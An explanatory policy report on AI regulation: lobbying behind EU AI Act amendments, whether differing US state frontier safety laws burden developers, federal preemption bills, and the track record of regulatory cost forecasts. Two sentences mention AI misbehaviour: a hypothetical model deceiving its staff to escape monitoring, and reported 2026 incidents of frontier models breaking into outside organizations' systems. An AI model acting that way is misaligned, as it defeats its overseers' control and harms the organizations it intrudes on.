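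Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė recommended that the Parliament ask for clearer evidence for each major amendment, including the savings for each type of company. The Commission had said small firms and small mid-caps would benefit most, but its calculation does not support this, because it includes €2.5 million for small mid-caps and no separate figure for small firms. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė also recommended providing guidance and standards first and reopening the law only where clearly necessary.

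### Industry requests and the Commission's text

In January 2026, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the Commission had simply adopted the wishes of large technology companies. Their report, *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*, compared eight proposed changes with lobbying papers from companies and trade groups. Five of the changes concern data protection and privacy, which a separate omnibus proposal covers. The other three concern the AI Act: the delay, the end of registration for exempted systems, and wider permission to use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or political beliefs, to detect bias.

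For seven of the eight changes, the groups found a similar request from large technology companies or their trade associations. They attributed the eighth, looser rules on automated decisions, mainly to insurers. The AI literacy change, which has the largest claimed saving, is not on their list.

Some of the Commission's proposals closely matched industry requests, while others matched only in part. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect bias, and Google asked the EU to extend this to all AI systems and general-purpose models, which the Commission proposed. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems and the databases altogether, but the Commission proposed to drop registration only for systems that providers had judged not to be high-risk. Google also wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests to see the data held about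 them if answering took disproportionate effort. The Commission's text let companies refuse when people abused this right for purposes other than protecting their data.

A match between a company's request and the Commission's proposal does not prove that the company caused the change, because the company and the Commission may have been responding to the same problem. Public authorities and companies of all sizes told the Commission that they would struggle to meet the August 2026 deadline. The standards were also late, which gave the Commission a reason to propose a delay regardless of what Google or Meta wanted.

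The method also makes matches easy to find. The Commission received 513 responses to its call for evidence in autumn 2025, so almost any amendment would resemble something someone had requested. The campaigners started from the Commission's changes and looked for similar requests, so their comparison leaves out the requests it refused, even though they quote some of them. Meta wanted a pause in applying and enforcing the whole Act, but the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. DIGITALEUROPE wanted at least 12 months between the publication of standards and the start of the high-risk duties, and the Commission offered six for listed uses.

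The groups also report that the technology industry's yearly spending on lobbying the EU rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. This shows that companies had the means and motive to influence the proposal, but not which changes they obtained.

Even proof that lobbying influenced a change would not settle whether the change was justified. The delay had independent support because the standards were late, regardless of who complained. The proposal to end registration had much less support, since the Commission found a saving of only €100 per company.

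Lawmakers kept the AI Act's registration requirement in a simpler form, allowed wider use of sensitive data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and accepted the delay, with the fixed dates that CCIA's European branch had requested. The Commission had already proposed those dates as the latest possible start, so the match is weak evidence that CCIA influenced the decision.

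## Are differing US state AI laws a real burden?

Differences between state laws on frontier safety add little to developers' costs, because California, New York and Illinois have enacted mostly the same duties. State and local rules on automated decisions differ much more, and they cover firms with far less money. The leading bill in Congress would override the frontier laws but leave most of the automated-decision rules in place, so it would relieve the smaller burden.

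### The patchwork argument

An AI developer usually sells the same model in every state. If each state passes its own law, the developer has to check the model against up to fifty sets of definitions, deadlines and reporting channels. Training a separate model for each state would cost too much, so the developer will tend to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. That state's legislators then shape what people in the other forty-nine can buy, although those people never elected them. Even a law that adds no new duties costs money, because the developer's lawyers have to check whether it does.

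Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Reason reported objections to his position. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy analyst, said that fifty state transparency laws would be burdensome and could "actually make models less legible". That could happen if each state required its own format, since readers would have to reconcile fifty accounts of one model. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said that the leading state proposals went beyond transparency and included audits, assessments of algorithms and, in some cases, criminal penalties.

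The cost could be large if the laws had nothing in common. Rinehart's highest estimate for the original RAISE bill was 2,810 hours in the first year. At that rate, complying with fifty unrelated laws would take 140,500 hours and cost about $21 million at $150 an hour, or about 4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

Only part of what a company spends on complying with state AI laws is due to differences between them. To find that part, an analyst would add up the cost of complying with every state's law, then subtract the cost of complying with one national law as strict as the strictest of them. If only Illinois requires an audit, the result doesn't include the auditor's fee, because the national law would require the same audit. It does include the cost of the time spent filling in a second form about the same incident.

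### How many state AI laws are there?

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of AI bills in state legislatures, which is far larger than the number of laws a developer has to follow.

| What is counted | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | Over 1,000 in 2025, according to the White House | Frontier transparency bills in Michigan and Utah |
| Measures adopted | About 100 in 38 states in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures | Virginia's SB 384, which orders a study |
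| Laws affecting how private companies build or use AI | About 20 in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank | Connecticut's SB 5, on layoffs |
| Frontier safety laws | Three by December 2026 | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 |

The first three counts come from organizations that define "AI bill" differently, so they give only a sense of scale. They also cover only 2025, while the last row is a running total.

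Failed bills take up lobbyists' time but create no compliance work. Many enacted laws aren't aimed at AI developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes two from 2026. Virginia's legislators considered licensing outside verifiers of AI models, but the law they passed only asks a commission to study the idea. Connecticut's law requires employers that announce mass layoffs to tell the state whether AI played a part.

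The number of frontier AI laws could grow. In October, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that stronger state laws were imminent after a summer of incidents involving AI models.

### Frontier safety: three laws, mostly one set of duties

New York's original RAISE Act would have made the patchwork argument much stronger. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required a yearly outside audit and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* explains that the amendments Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 removed the deployment ban and the audit, cut the fines and copied several definitions from California's law nearly word for word.

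Illinois followed in July with a law built on the same template. The table compares the three, using the law firms' summaries.

| Duty | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | Work for a developer covered by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds; only models developed, deployed or operated in New York | Same thresholds | One analysis, with small differences |
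| Safety framework | Published, reviewed yearly | Identical | Substantially the same, from January 2028 | Once |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Identical | Substantially the same | Once |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | One investigation, three reports |
| Ownership filing and fees | None | Filing every two years | Filing every year | Two filings, two sets of fees |
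| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, anonymous channel | No special rules | Also monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors | One channel, built to Illinois's terms |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 | Once, for Illinois |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Penalties can add up |
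| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Three contacts |

Developers need to write the most expensive documents only once. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, California and New York require identical frameworks and model reports. Both also require a summary, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, and the developer can send the same summary to two offices.

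The strictest state does set the rule for incident reports. If a developer discovers that a model has deceived its staff to escape monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, New York requires a report within 72 hours of the developer having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California allows 15 days, but a company that has already reported to New York gains little by delaying its California report. The main burden of the shorter deadline is that the developer has to judge an event before it has finished investigating, and may report some events that turn out not to qualify. The New York report needs only the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

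Penalties are a better example of the cost of differing state laws. One false statement in a framework could violate all three laws, and the three attorneys general could seek a combined maximum of $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a repeat. If a single law with New York's penalties applied instead, the maximums would be $1 million and $3 million.

A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates the rest of the burden. Suppose a developer has six incidents a year, spends ten hours adapting each report for each of two extra states, and spends 60 hours on a second ownership filing. At $150 an hour, those 180 hours cost $27,000. If outside lawyers also spend 100 hours comparing the laws at $1,000 an hour, the total is $127,000, or 0.025% of $500 million in revenue. Legal fees make up most of the total, and their share would rise with each state that passed a law, even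 an identical one.

Illinois's audit costs more than any of these, but differences between the states don't cause that cost. The FRONTIER Act would also require a yearly independent audit of large developers. A company that objects to paying for an audit is objecting to Illinois's policy, and a uniform federal rule that included audits wouldn't resolve that objection.

Law firms that advise developers disagree about whether the three state laws form a patchwork or a national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says Illinois has added to an "emerging patchwork". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the result as essentially a national framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws a de facto national standard but warns that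 developers will have to plan for each state's own requirements. The duties in the three laws support the second and third descriptions better than the first.

Before Illinois acted, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) concluded that frontier developers were not yet facing the substantial extra burden that supporters of preemption had predicted. Illinois's audit requirement weakens that conclusion a little, since it shows that a state can copy the template and still add an expensive duty.

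New York's requirements could also diverge from California's without another law, because New York's new office can add reporting and publication requirements through its own rules. California gave its agencies no similar power. Developers would have a stronger complaint if the office used this power often.

### Automated decisions: laws that differ in kind

Laws on automated decisions cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants across the United States can face several unlike duties:

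- In California, businesses must notify people and let them opt out.
- In New York City, employers can't use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year.
- In Colorado, a law signed in May 2026 relies mainly on notice.

Here a seller can't do the work once, because no jurisdiction's rule includes the others. An opt-out requires another way to process the people who use it, and a bias audit requires data on how the tool scores different groups. A notice alone requires neither. To meet the strictest requirements everywhere, a seller would have to build all of these functions.

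These laws also cover smaller companies, since they have no computing threshold. California's officials estimated that the state's rule would take each firm 240 to 360 hours in the first year. If ten states each passed a rule requiring that much work and none of the work carried over, a firm would need 2,400 to 3,600 hours, or one to two full-time employees. That would be about a quarter to a third of the staff of a five-person company. Real rules would partly overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but this is the field where the patchwork argument is a serious one for small firms.

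Colorado's experience also shows that state laws can change quickly under pressure. Its 2024 AI Act, the first broad state AI law, required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in important decisions. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. Governor Jared Polis signed the notice-based replacement before any court had ruled.

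The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The change probably cut companies' costs, but partly by removing protections.

### The states' case for acting first

Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, so a state that had agreed in 2025 to wait for one would still have had none when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations' systems in the summer of 2026. SB 53 was the only American frontier safety law in force at the time.

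A few large states can also set something close to a national rule when they agree. According to Dougherty (2026), Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, and few developers could give up that many customers. Critics of the patchwork object that three legislatures are setting terms for the whole country, though supporters can answer that those terms are mostly alike.

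Some of the content of a proposed federal bill already comes from the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the bill Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June 2026 closely tracked the states' rules on frameworks, model reports and incidents.

Some states also allow federal standards to replace some of their own requirements. New York and California can let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent, though the developer must still send New York a copy of each federal report. Illinois has a similar provision but accepts a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as those Illinois requires.

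Another argument is that enforcement shouldn't depend on one administration. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended the June draft by saying that state attorneys general would share enforcement so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". Companies would have one set of duties, and no single agency would decide whether to enforce them.

The case for state regulation is weaker on expertise. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require classified information, which federal agencies have and state offices usually lack. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither California nor New York has set out how officials should analyze the incident and risk reports they receive. A developer could reasonably object to sending three agencies a report that none of them is equipped to use.

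### Do preemption proposals replace state rules or just remove them?

The burden of conflicting state laws is a reason to have one rule rather than none, because a single federal duty would be enough to remove the conflict. Supporters of a proposal that removes state duties without creating a federal one need to argue separately that those duties weren't worth their cost in any state.

| Proposal | State laws it targeted | Federal duty in their place | Result by December 2026 |
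|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Nearly all laws restricting AI, at first for ten years | None | The Senate removed it 99 to 1 in July 2025 |
| Language for the 2025 defense bill | State AI laws, by blocking enforcement | None | Republicans dropped it |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Laws the administration considers onerous | None directly | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
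| White House framework, March 2026 | State laws that conflict with a national standard | A "minimally burdensome" standard for Congress to write | Recommendations only |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Frameworks, model and incident reports, outside verification | Revised and introduced as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | State duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, with more outside checking | In committee |
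| Anthropic's draft, leaked October 2026 | Frontier safety laws, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Outside evaluation without licensing of evaluators | Anthropic says it will revise the text |

#### The 2025 attempts

The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with an exception for laws that helped AI. Supporters offered to shorten it to five years before the Senate removed it. Because it covered both the frontier AI laws and the hiring rules, it would have ended the differences between state laws in the field where they matter most, but without putting any protections in their place.

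In November 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws. Some Republicans had suggested compromises that would have let states pass laws to protect children or prevent fraud, but the effort ended when Republicans dropped the block from the defense bill (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). Amodei later criticized the 2025 attempts for trying to stop the states without any federal legislation.

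#### Executive action

President Trump signed the executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that a leaked draft had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order didn't mention it.

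The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard that would override state laws. Such a standard would have imposed a federal duty of a kind, but Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has the legal authority to adopt one.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a statement treating a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. No court has settled the question, and Colorado's rewrite of its law removed the most likely test case.

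The White House framework of March 2026 did ask Congress for a national standard, which fits the burden argument better than the earlier attempts. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". How much protection states would have given up depends on what Congress would have put in the standard.

#### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was the first serious attempt to replace state rules with federal ones. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft's sponsors cited the need for uniformity as one reason for it. The draft would have required large frontier developers to hire a licensed outside verifier within a year and every six months after that. None of the three state laws requires that much outside checking.

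The draft, however, would have overridden at least one state rule without replacing it. It barred state laws that specifically regulated "the development of an AI model" but spared laws on how companies use and offer AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the overridden laws would have included California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. The Future of Privacy Forum's account of the draft's duties includes no federal equivalent.

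The draft's boundary between development and use could also have created new uncertainty. A state law requiring chatbot companies to tell users they are talking to a machine would probably survive. If the law also required companies to train the chatbot differently, a court might have to decide whether the state had regulated development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but worse than nothing as written because it overrode so many state laws.

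#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas where the bill creates federal duties. The sponsors narrowed this clause before introducing the bill in July. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" leaves some doubt about existing laws, but the sponsors could easily clear that up.

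Of the proposals, this one matches the burden argument best. A developer would write one framework, report incidents to one federal official and face one yearly audit. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and enforce the rules. Laws protecting minors, generally applicable laws and rules for companies that use AI would stay in force. Whistleblower protections probably would too, because they fall outside the three areas. Developers would then still have to comply with California's and Illinois's whistleblower rules.

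The bill doesn't fully replace the state requirements, because it defines a large developer differently. A big retailer with one frontier model and little other AI spending could lose its state duty to publish a framework and face a much lighter federal duty instead.

The bill also keeps the state and local rules on automated decisions, where the duties differ most. That may be sensible, because Congress could not fairly displace the states' rules on hiring software without first writing a federal one. But a startup that supports the bill because it struggles to comply with differing hiring laws would get no help from it.

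#### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic's draft would override similar state frontier laws to the FRONTIER Act but replace them with weaker duties. According to Hashim, outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department's judgment. States could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

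Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would change the bill. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough".

Amodei then took a different position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Mowshowitz, who has criticized Anthropic's policies, agreed. He would accept federal preemption on subjects such as content labeling and deepfakes, but not on frontier safety.

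#### Where the question stands in December 2026

No federal statute overrides state AI laws. SB 53 remains in force, and New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely for a bill still in committee.

The next House will have a Democratic majority, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the sponsors' bill is already changing. In a summary published on 19 November, Trahan calls for "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep those that are more protective.

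A federal floor, which states could exceed, would answer much of the safety advocates' objection but give companies less of the uniformity they want. If the federal deadline for incident reports were 72 hours, a state could still require them within 48. Developers would benefit mainly if a credible federal law gave other states less reason to write their own.

It could also be hard to tell which law is more protective. A state might require reports within 24 hours but only for deaths, while the federal law might allow 72 hours but also cover near misses. Congress would have to say who decides which law is more protective, or developers would have to follow both until a court ruled.

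## How accurate have industry cost forecasts been in other fields?

Industry forecasts of the cost of safety and environmental rules have often been too high, in some well-known cases several times the actual cost. Researchers have tested government forecasts more thoroughly and found that agencies overestimate the total cost of a rule more often than they underestimate it, partly because firms do less than the rule requires. Both kinds of forecast tend to leave out costs such as withdrawn products and lost investment, which studies of the EU's data protection law suggest can be large.

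### Government forecasts

The best-known test is Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000). It compares cost forecasts for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety, with studies of their actual costs. Agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

A rule's total cost can fall below the forecast even if its cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, does not. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, and only 50 comply. The total cost is half the forecast, although each complying factory paid what the agency expected. The public also gets about half the benefit, so the benefit per dollar is about the same as forecast.

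The table gives results for the 25 rules in the study's earlier draft, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999). A forecast counts as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or within the forecast's own margin of error.

| What the agency forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
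| Cost per unit | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The two federal agencies that wrote most of these rules, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, overestimated the cost per unit for six rules and underestimated it for six. The other six overestimates came from state and foreign rules. Agencies also overestimated costs for seven of the eight rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Such rules were rare in general, so their large share of the sample probably makes overestimates look more common than they are.

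The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) applies the same 25% test to a larger set of 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996. Agencies overestimated the costs of 16 rules, underestimated the costs of 12 and were accurate on 12. The other 7 had no later cost figure. Without efficiency standards for home appliances, there are 12 overestimates and 12 underestimates. Of the EPA's 18 rules, six were overestimated, six underestimated and six accurate.

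Agencies did worse on benefits, which they overestimated for 19 rules and underestimated for only 2. For anyone who discounts an agency's cost forecast, this is a reason to discount its benefit forecast too.

The two studies sometimes disagree about the same rule. A 1970s federal rule required coke plants, which bake coal for steelmaking, to reduce workers' exposure to fumes. The plants spent far less than forecast, so Harrington and colleagues recorded an overestimate of total cost. The Office of Management and Budget recorded an underestimate, because the plants had spent little only after the required equipment proved unworkable. The office also warned that its 47 rules were those researchers had happened to study, and that they made up less than 10% of the major rules of the period.

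Later work has not produced a firmer estimate. The EPA (2014) reviewed its own rules in four case studies, but a shortage of data on what firms had spent limited the results. Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018) summarizes 34 comparisons across 24 rules and finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in a substantially different way than the agency had assumed. Only a few of the studies could determine a rule's total cost.

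### Industry forecasts

Harrington and colleagues left industry forecasts out of their comparison because they thought companies had a reason to exaggerate. They do describe a 1980 study by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which compared EPA and industry forecasts of spending on pollution equipment with what each industry reported spending. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. The figures covered whole industries rather than single rules, so it is hard to tell which spending was due to regulation.

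Most other evidence consists of individual cases, often collected by supporters of regulation. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce published *Industry Claims about the Costs of the Clean Air Act* (2009) while promoting a climate bill that industry groups said would be expensive. It reports that industry groups estimated in 1990 that amending the Clean Air Act would cost $51 billion to $91 billion a year, or $83 billion to $148 billion in 2009 dollars. The EPA later estimated the cost at $31 billion for 2010. If that estimate is right, the industry forecasts were about three to five times too high.

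The committee also quotes Ford, which testified in 1989 that it did not have the technology to meet new limits on exhaust fumes and saw none "on the horizon". Carmakers began selling vehicles that met the limits in 1993. Cases like this show that confident claims of impossibility can be wrong, but not how often, because the committee chose them to make its point.

### The sulfur dioxide program

The most famous case is the American program to reduce acid rain, which Congress created in 1990. Coal-fired power plants release sulfur dioxide, which turns into acid in the atmosphere. The law limited total emissions and gave each plant allowances, each permitting one ton. A plant that cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that could not, or save them for later. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that the first phase began in 1995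 with 263 of the dirtiest generating units, and the second extended the limit to about 3,200 units in 2000.

Utilities had commissioned their own cost forecast, which the head of the Southern Company presented to Congress in 1989 for the industry's trade association. Weiss and Kong quote the executive in *Fool Me Twice, Shame on Me*, an article for a think tank that supports environmental regulation. Ellerman's *Ex Post Evaluation of Tradable Permits* (2003) collects other forecasts and compares them with estimates based on what plants did.

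| Figure | Cost per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities' forecast, 1989 | $5.5 billion, then $7.1 billion | To 2000, then 2000–2010 | Weiss and Kong |
| Other forecasts for the trading program | $2.3–6.0 billion | Once fully in force | Ellerman |
| Two later studies of actual compliance | $0.7–0.9 billion | 1995 and 1996 | Ellerman |
| New projections from the same two studies | $1.0–1.4 billion | 2010 | Ellerman |

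Ellerman, who worked on one of the two studies, considers $750 million a year the best estimate of the cost in the first years. The utilities' forecast for the 1990s was about seven times that, and their forecast for the following decade was five to seven times the later projections. These ratios are approximate because the forecasts and the later studies use dollars from different years, and because the acid rain provisions also limited a second pollutant.

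Some accounts overstate the forecasting error. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce compares the utilities' forecast of $1,000 to $1,500 per allowance and the EPA's forecast of $750 with actual prices, which stayed below $250 until 2003. Some advocates of regulation concluded from comparisons like this that the program cost a tenth of what experts had expected.

Smith, Platt and Ellerman (1998), in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions*, object that an allowance's price is not the average cost of cutting a ton. Allowances were cheap in the early years because of a temporary surplus, and their price excluded what plants had already spent on equipment. The average cost was about $200 a ton, which was just below the early forecasts of $225 to $500 for the full program rather than a tenth of them.

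#### Why the program cost less

The biggest reason was railroad deregulation, which had little to do with the program. Deregulation was completed in 1980 and made it much cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power plants in the Midwest. Ellerman cites Carlson and colleagues, who found that the cost of removing one more ton of sulfur dioxide roughly halved between 1985 and 1994. They attributed 80% of the fall to cheaper low-sulfur coal and 20% to better technology. Many plants would have switched coal anyway, so the first phase required only about half the cuts that forecasters had expected.

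The rule's design also affected its cost. Forecasts ran as high as $7.5 billion a year for earlier bills that would have required many plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from exhaust gas. Carlson and colleagues estimated that, with 1995 prices and technology, the full program would cost $2.23 billion a year if each plant had a fixed limit and $1.51 billion with efficient trading.

The most accurate forecasts were the late ones that assumed plants would use this flexibility. The average cost in 1995 was 3% to 15% above those forecasts and 20% to 35% below forecasts that assumed little trading.

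Utilities also predicted that electricity rates would rise by 5.5% to 13.1% in ten states. Weiss and Kong call this unquestionably wrong, because rates in those states were on average 35% lower by 2006, after inflation. But rates depend on fuel prices and many other things, which could have lowered them by more than the program raised them, so this comparison can't measure the forecast's error.

### Why forecasts run high

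Firms often find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. In the early 1970s, according to Harrington and colleagues, US officials expected a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the limit took effect, farmers changed their practices and had to destroy three. Such adjustments are hard to predict, and a company has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest method for a rule that may never pass, so it quotes the price of equipment it can already buy.

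Officials also soften rules before they take effect, often without updating the forecast. One study that Harrington and colleagues cite found that officials made cost-saving changes while drafting all twelve rules it examined. In such cases the forecast may have been right for the original proposal. Similarly, a cost estimate for the June 2024 text of California's SB 1047 would have been out of date by August, because legislators had softened the bill.

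Companies gain from a high cost forecast if it persuades officials to weaken or drop a rule, but a company that expects to profit from the rule has a reason to forecast low costs. The chemical company DuPont, for example, held patents on several substitutes for CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, and may have seen a ban as a way to win customers from its rivals.

Government cost forecasts can run high even if officials have no motive to inflate them. Agencies often get their data from the regulated industry, and some publish a maximum cost in case a company challenges the rule in court. Industry is also quick to point out estimates that are too low, while nobody has as strong a reason to correct those that are too high.

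A delay can make a cost forecast look less accurate than it was. If companies' warnings postpone a rule by several years, the companies have time to develop cheaper ways to comply. Their forecast may have been accurate for a rule that took effect at once, and the later, lower cost would be partly a result of the delay.

### Why some forecasts run low

Forecasts mostly count what firms will spend on buying and running equipment. According to Harrington and colleagues' list of costs, American agencies only sometimes counted legal fees and waiting time, and did not count managers' attention, disrupted production, discouraged investment or slower innovation. Models of the whole economy suggest that these and other indirect effects raise the long-run cost of regulation to 30% to 50% above firms' direct spending.

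Researchers disagree about how large firms' hidden costs are. One study of the steel industry suggested that each dollar of reported spending on pollution control came with as much as $12 in total costs. Another, covering 11 industries, found that total costs rose by 80 cents for each reported dollar, because some of the spending also made production more efficient.

A rule can also cost more than expected when the technology it depends on arrives late. Morgenstern describes an EPA rule that required fuel companies to blend plant-based fuel into gasoline and diesel. The companies could buy credits instead, and in 2013 credit prices implied a cost up to 1,400% above the EPA's forecast. The agency had not allowed for delays in scaling up newer biofuels. Credit prices set only an upper limit on the real cost, and speculation probably raised them, but typical prices were also well above the forecast.

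Direct costs can also exceed forecasts. In the Office of Management and Budget's sample, the third brake light on cars cost about twice what the government had predicted, though it was still a cheap way to prevent crashes.

### What the EU's data protection law cost

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to any organization that handles the personal data of people in the EU. It is the closest precedent for AI rules whose effects have been measured, because it regulates digital products and covers firms of every size. When proposing the law in 2012, the European Commission predicted that replacing national laws with a single one would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year in administrative costs. That estimate left out the law's effects on what companies do, which economists have since studied.

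*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR, firms in the EU stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and processed 15% less. The economists calculated that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. Lawmakers intended some of this reduction, because the GDPR requires firms to keep only the data they need, but the cost to firms is still real.

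Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Their model implies that consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy. The law's effect is also hard to separate from other changes in the store at the time, because few developers were outside its reach and could serve as a comparison.

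Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found that young technology companies in the EU raised less money than their American counterparts after the law took effect. An early version from 2018 put the drop at 17.6% in the number of weekly deals and 39.6% in the size of the average deal. These figures cover only a few months, so they may partly reflect investors waiting to see how regulators would apply the law. A boom in American investment would also make the European drop look larger.

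There is evidence that small firms carried more of the GDPR's burden. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, estimated that the law cut the profits of exposed companies by 8% and their sales by 2%. Profits at small technology companies fell by almost twice the average, while large ones were hardly affected.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg examined the outside companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, notably Google, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

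These studies show that a law can impose heavy costs that don't appear in an estimate of paperwork, and that opponents can be right about who pays. None of them compares the GDPR's costs with the value of the privacy it protects, so they don't show that the law was a mistake.

### How a tobacco company promoted cost assessments

Even accurate cost forecasts can benefit a company if having to produce them slows legislation. Smith, Fooks, Collin and colleagues (2010), in *"Working the System"*, studied internal British American Tobacco documents made public through American lawsuits, and interviewed officials and lobbyists. In the 1990s the company campaigned to make the EU assess the effects of its laws on business before passing them. It worked through think tanks and recruited large companies from other industries, which made the campaign look less connected to tobacco.

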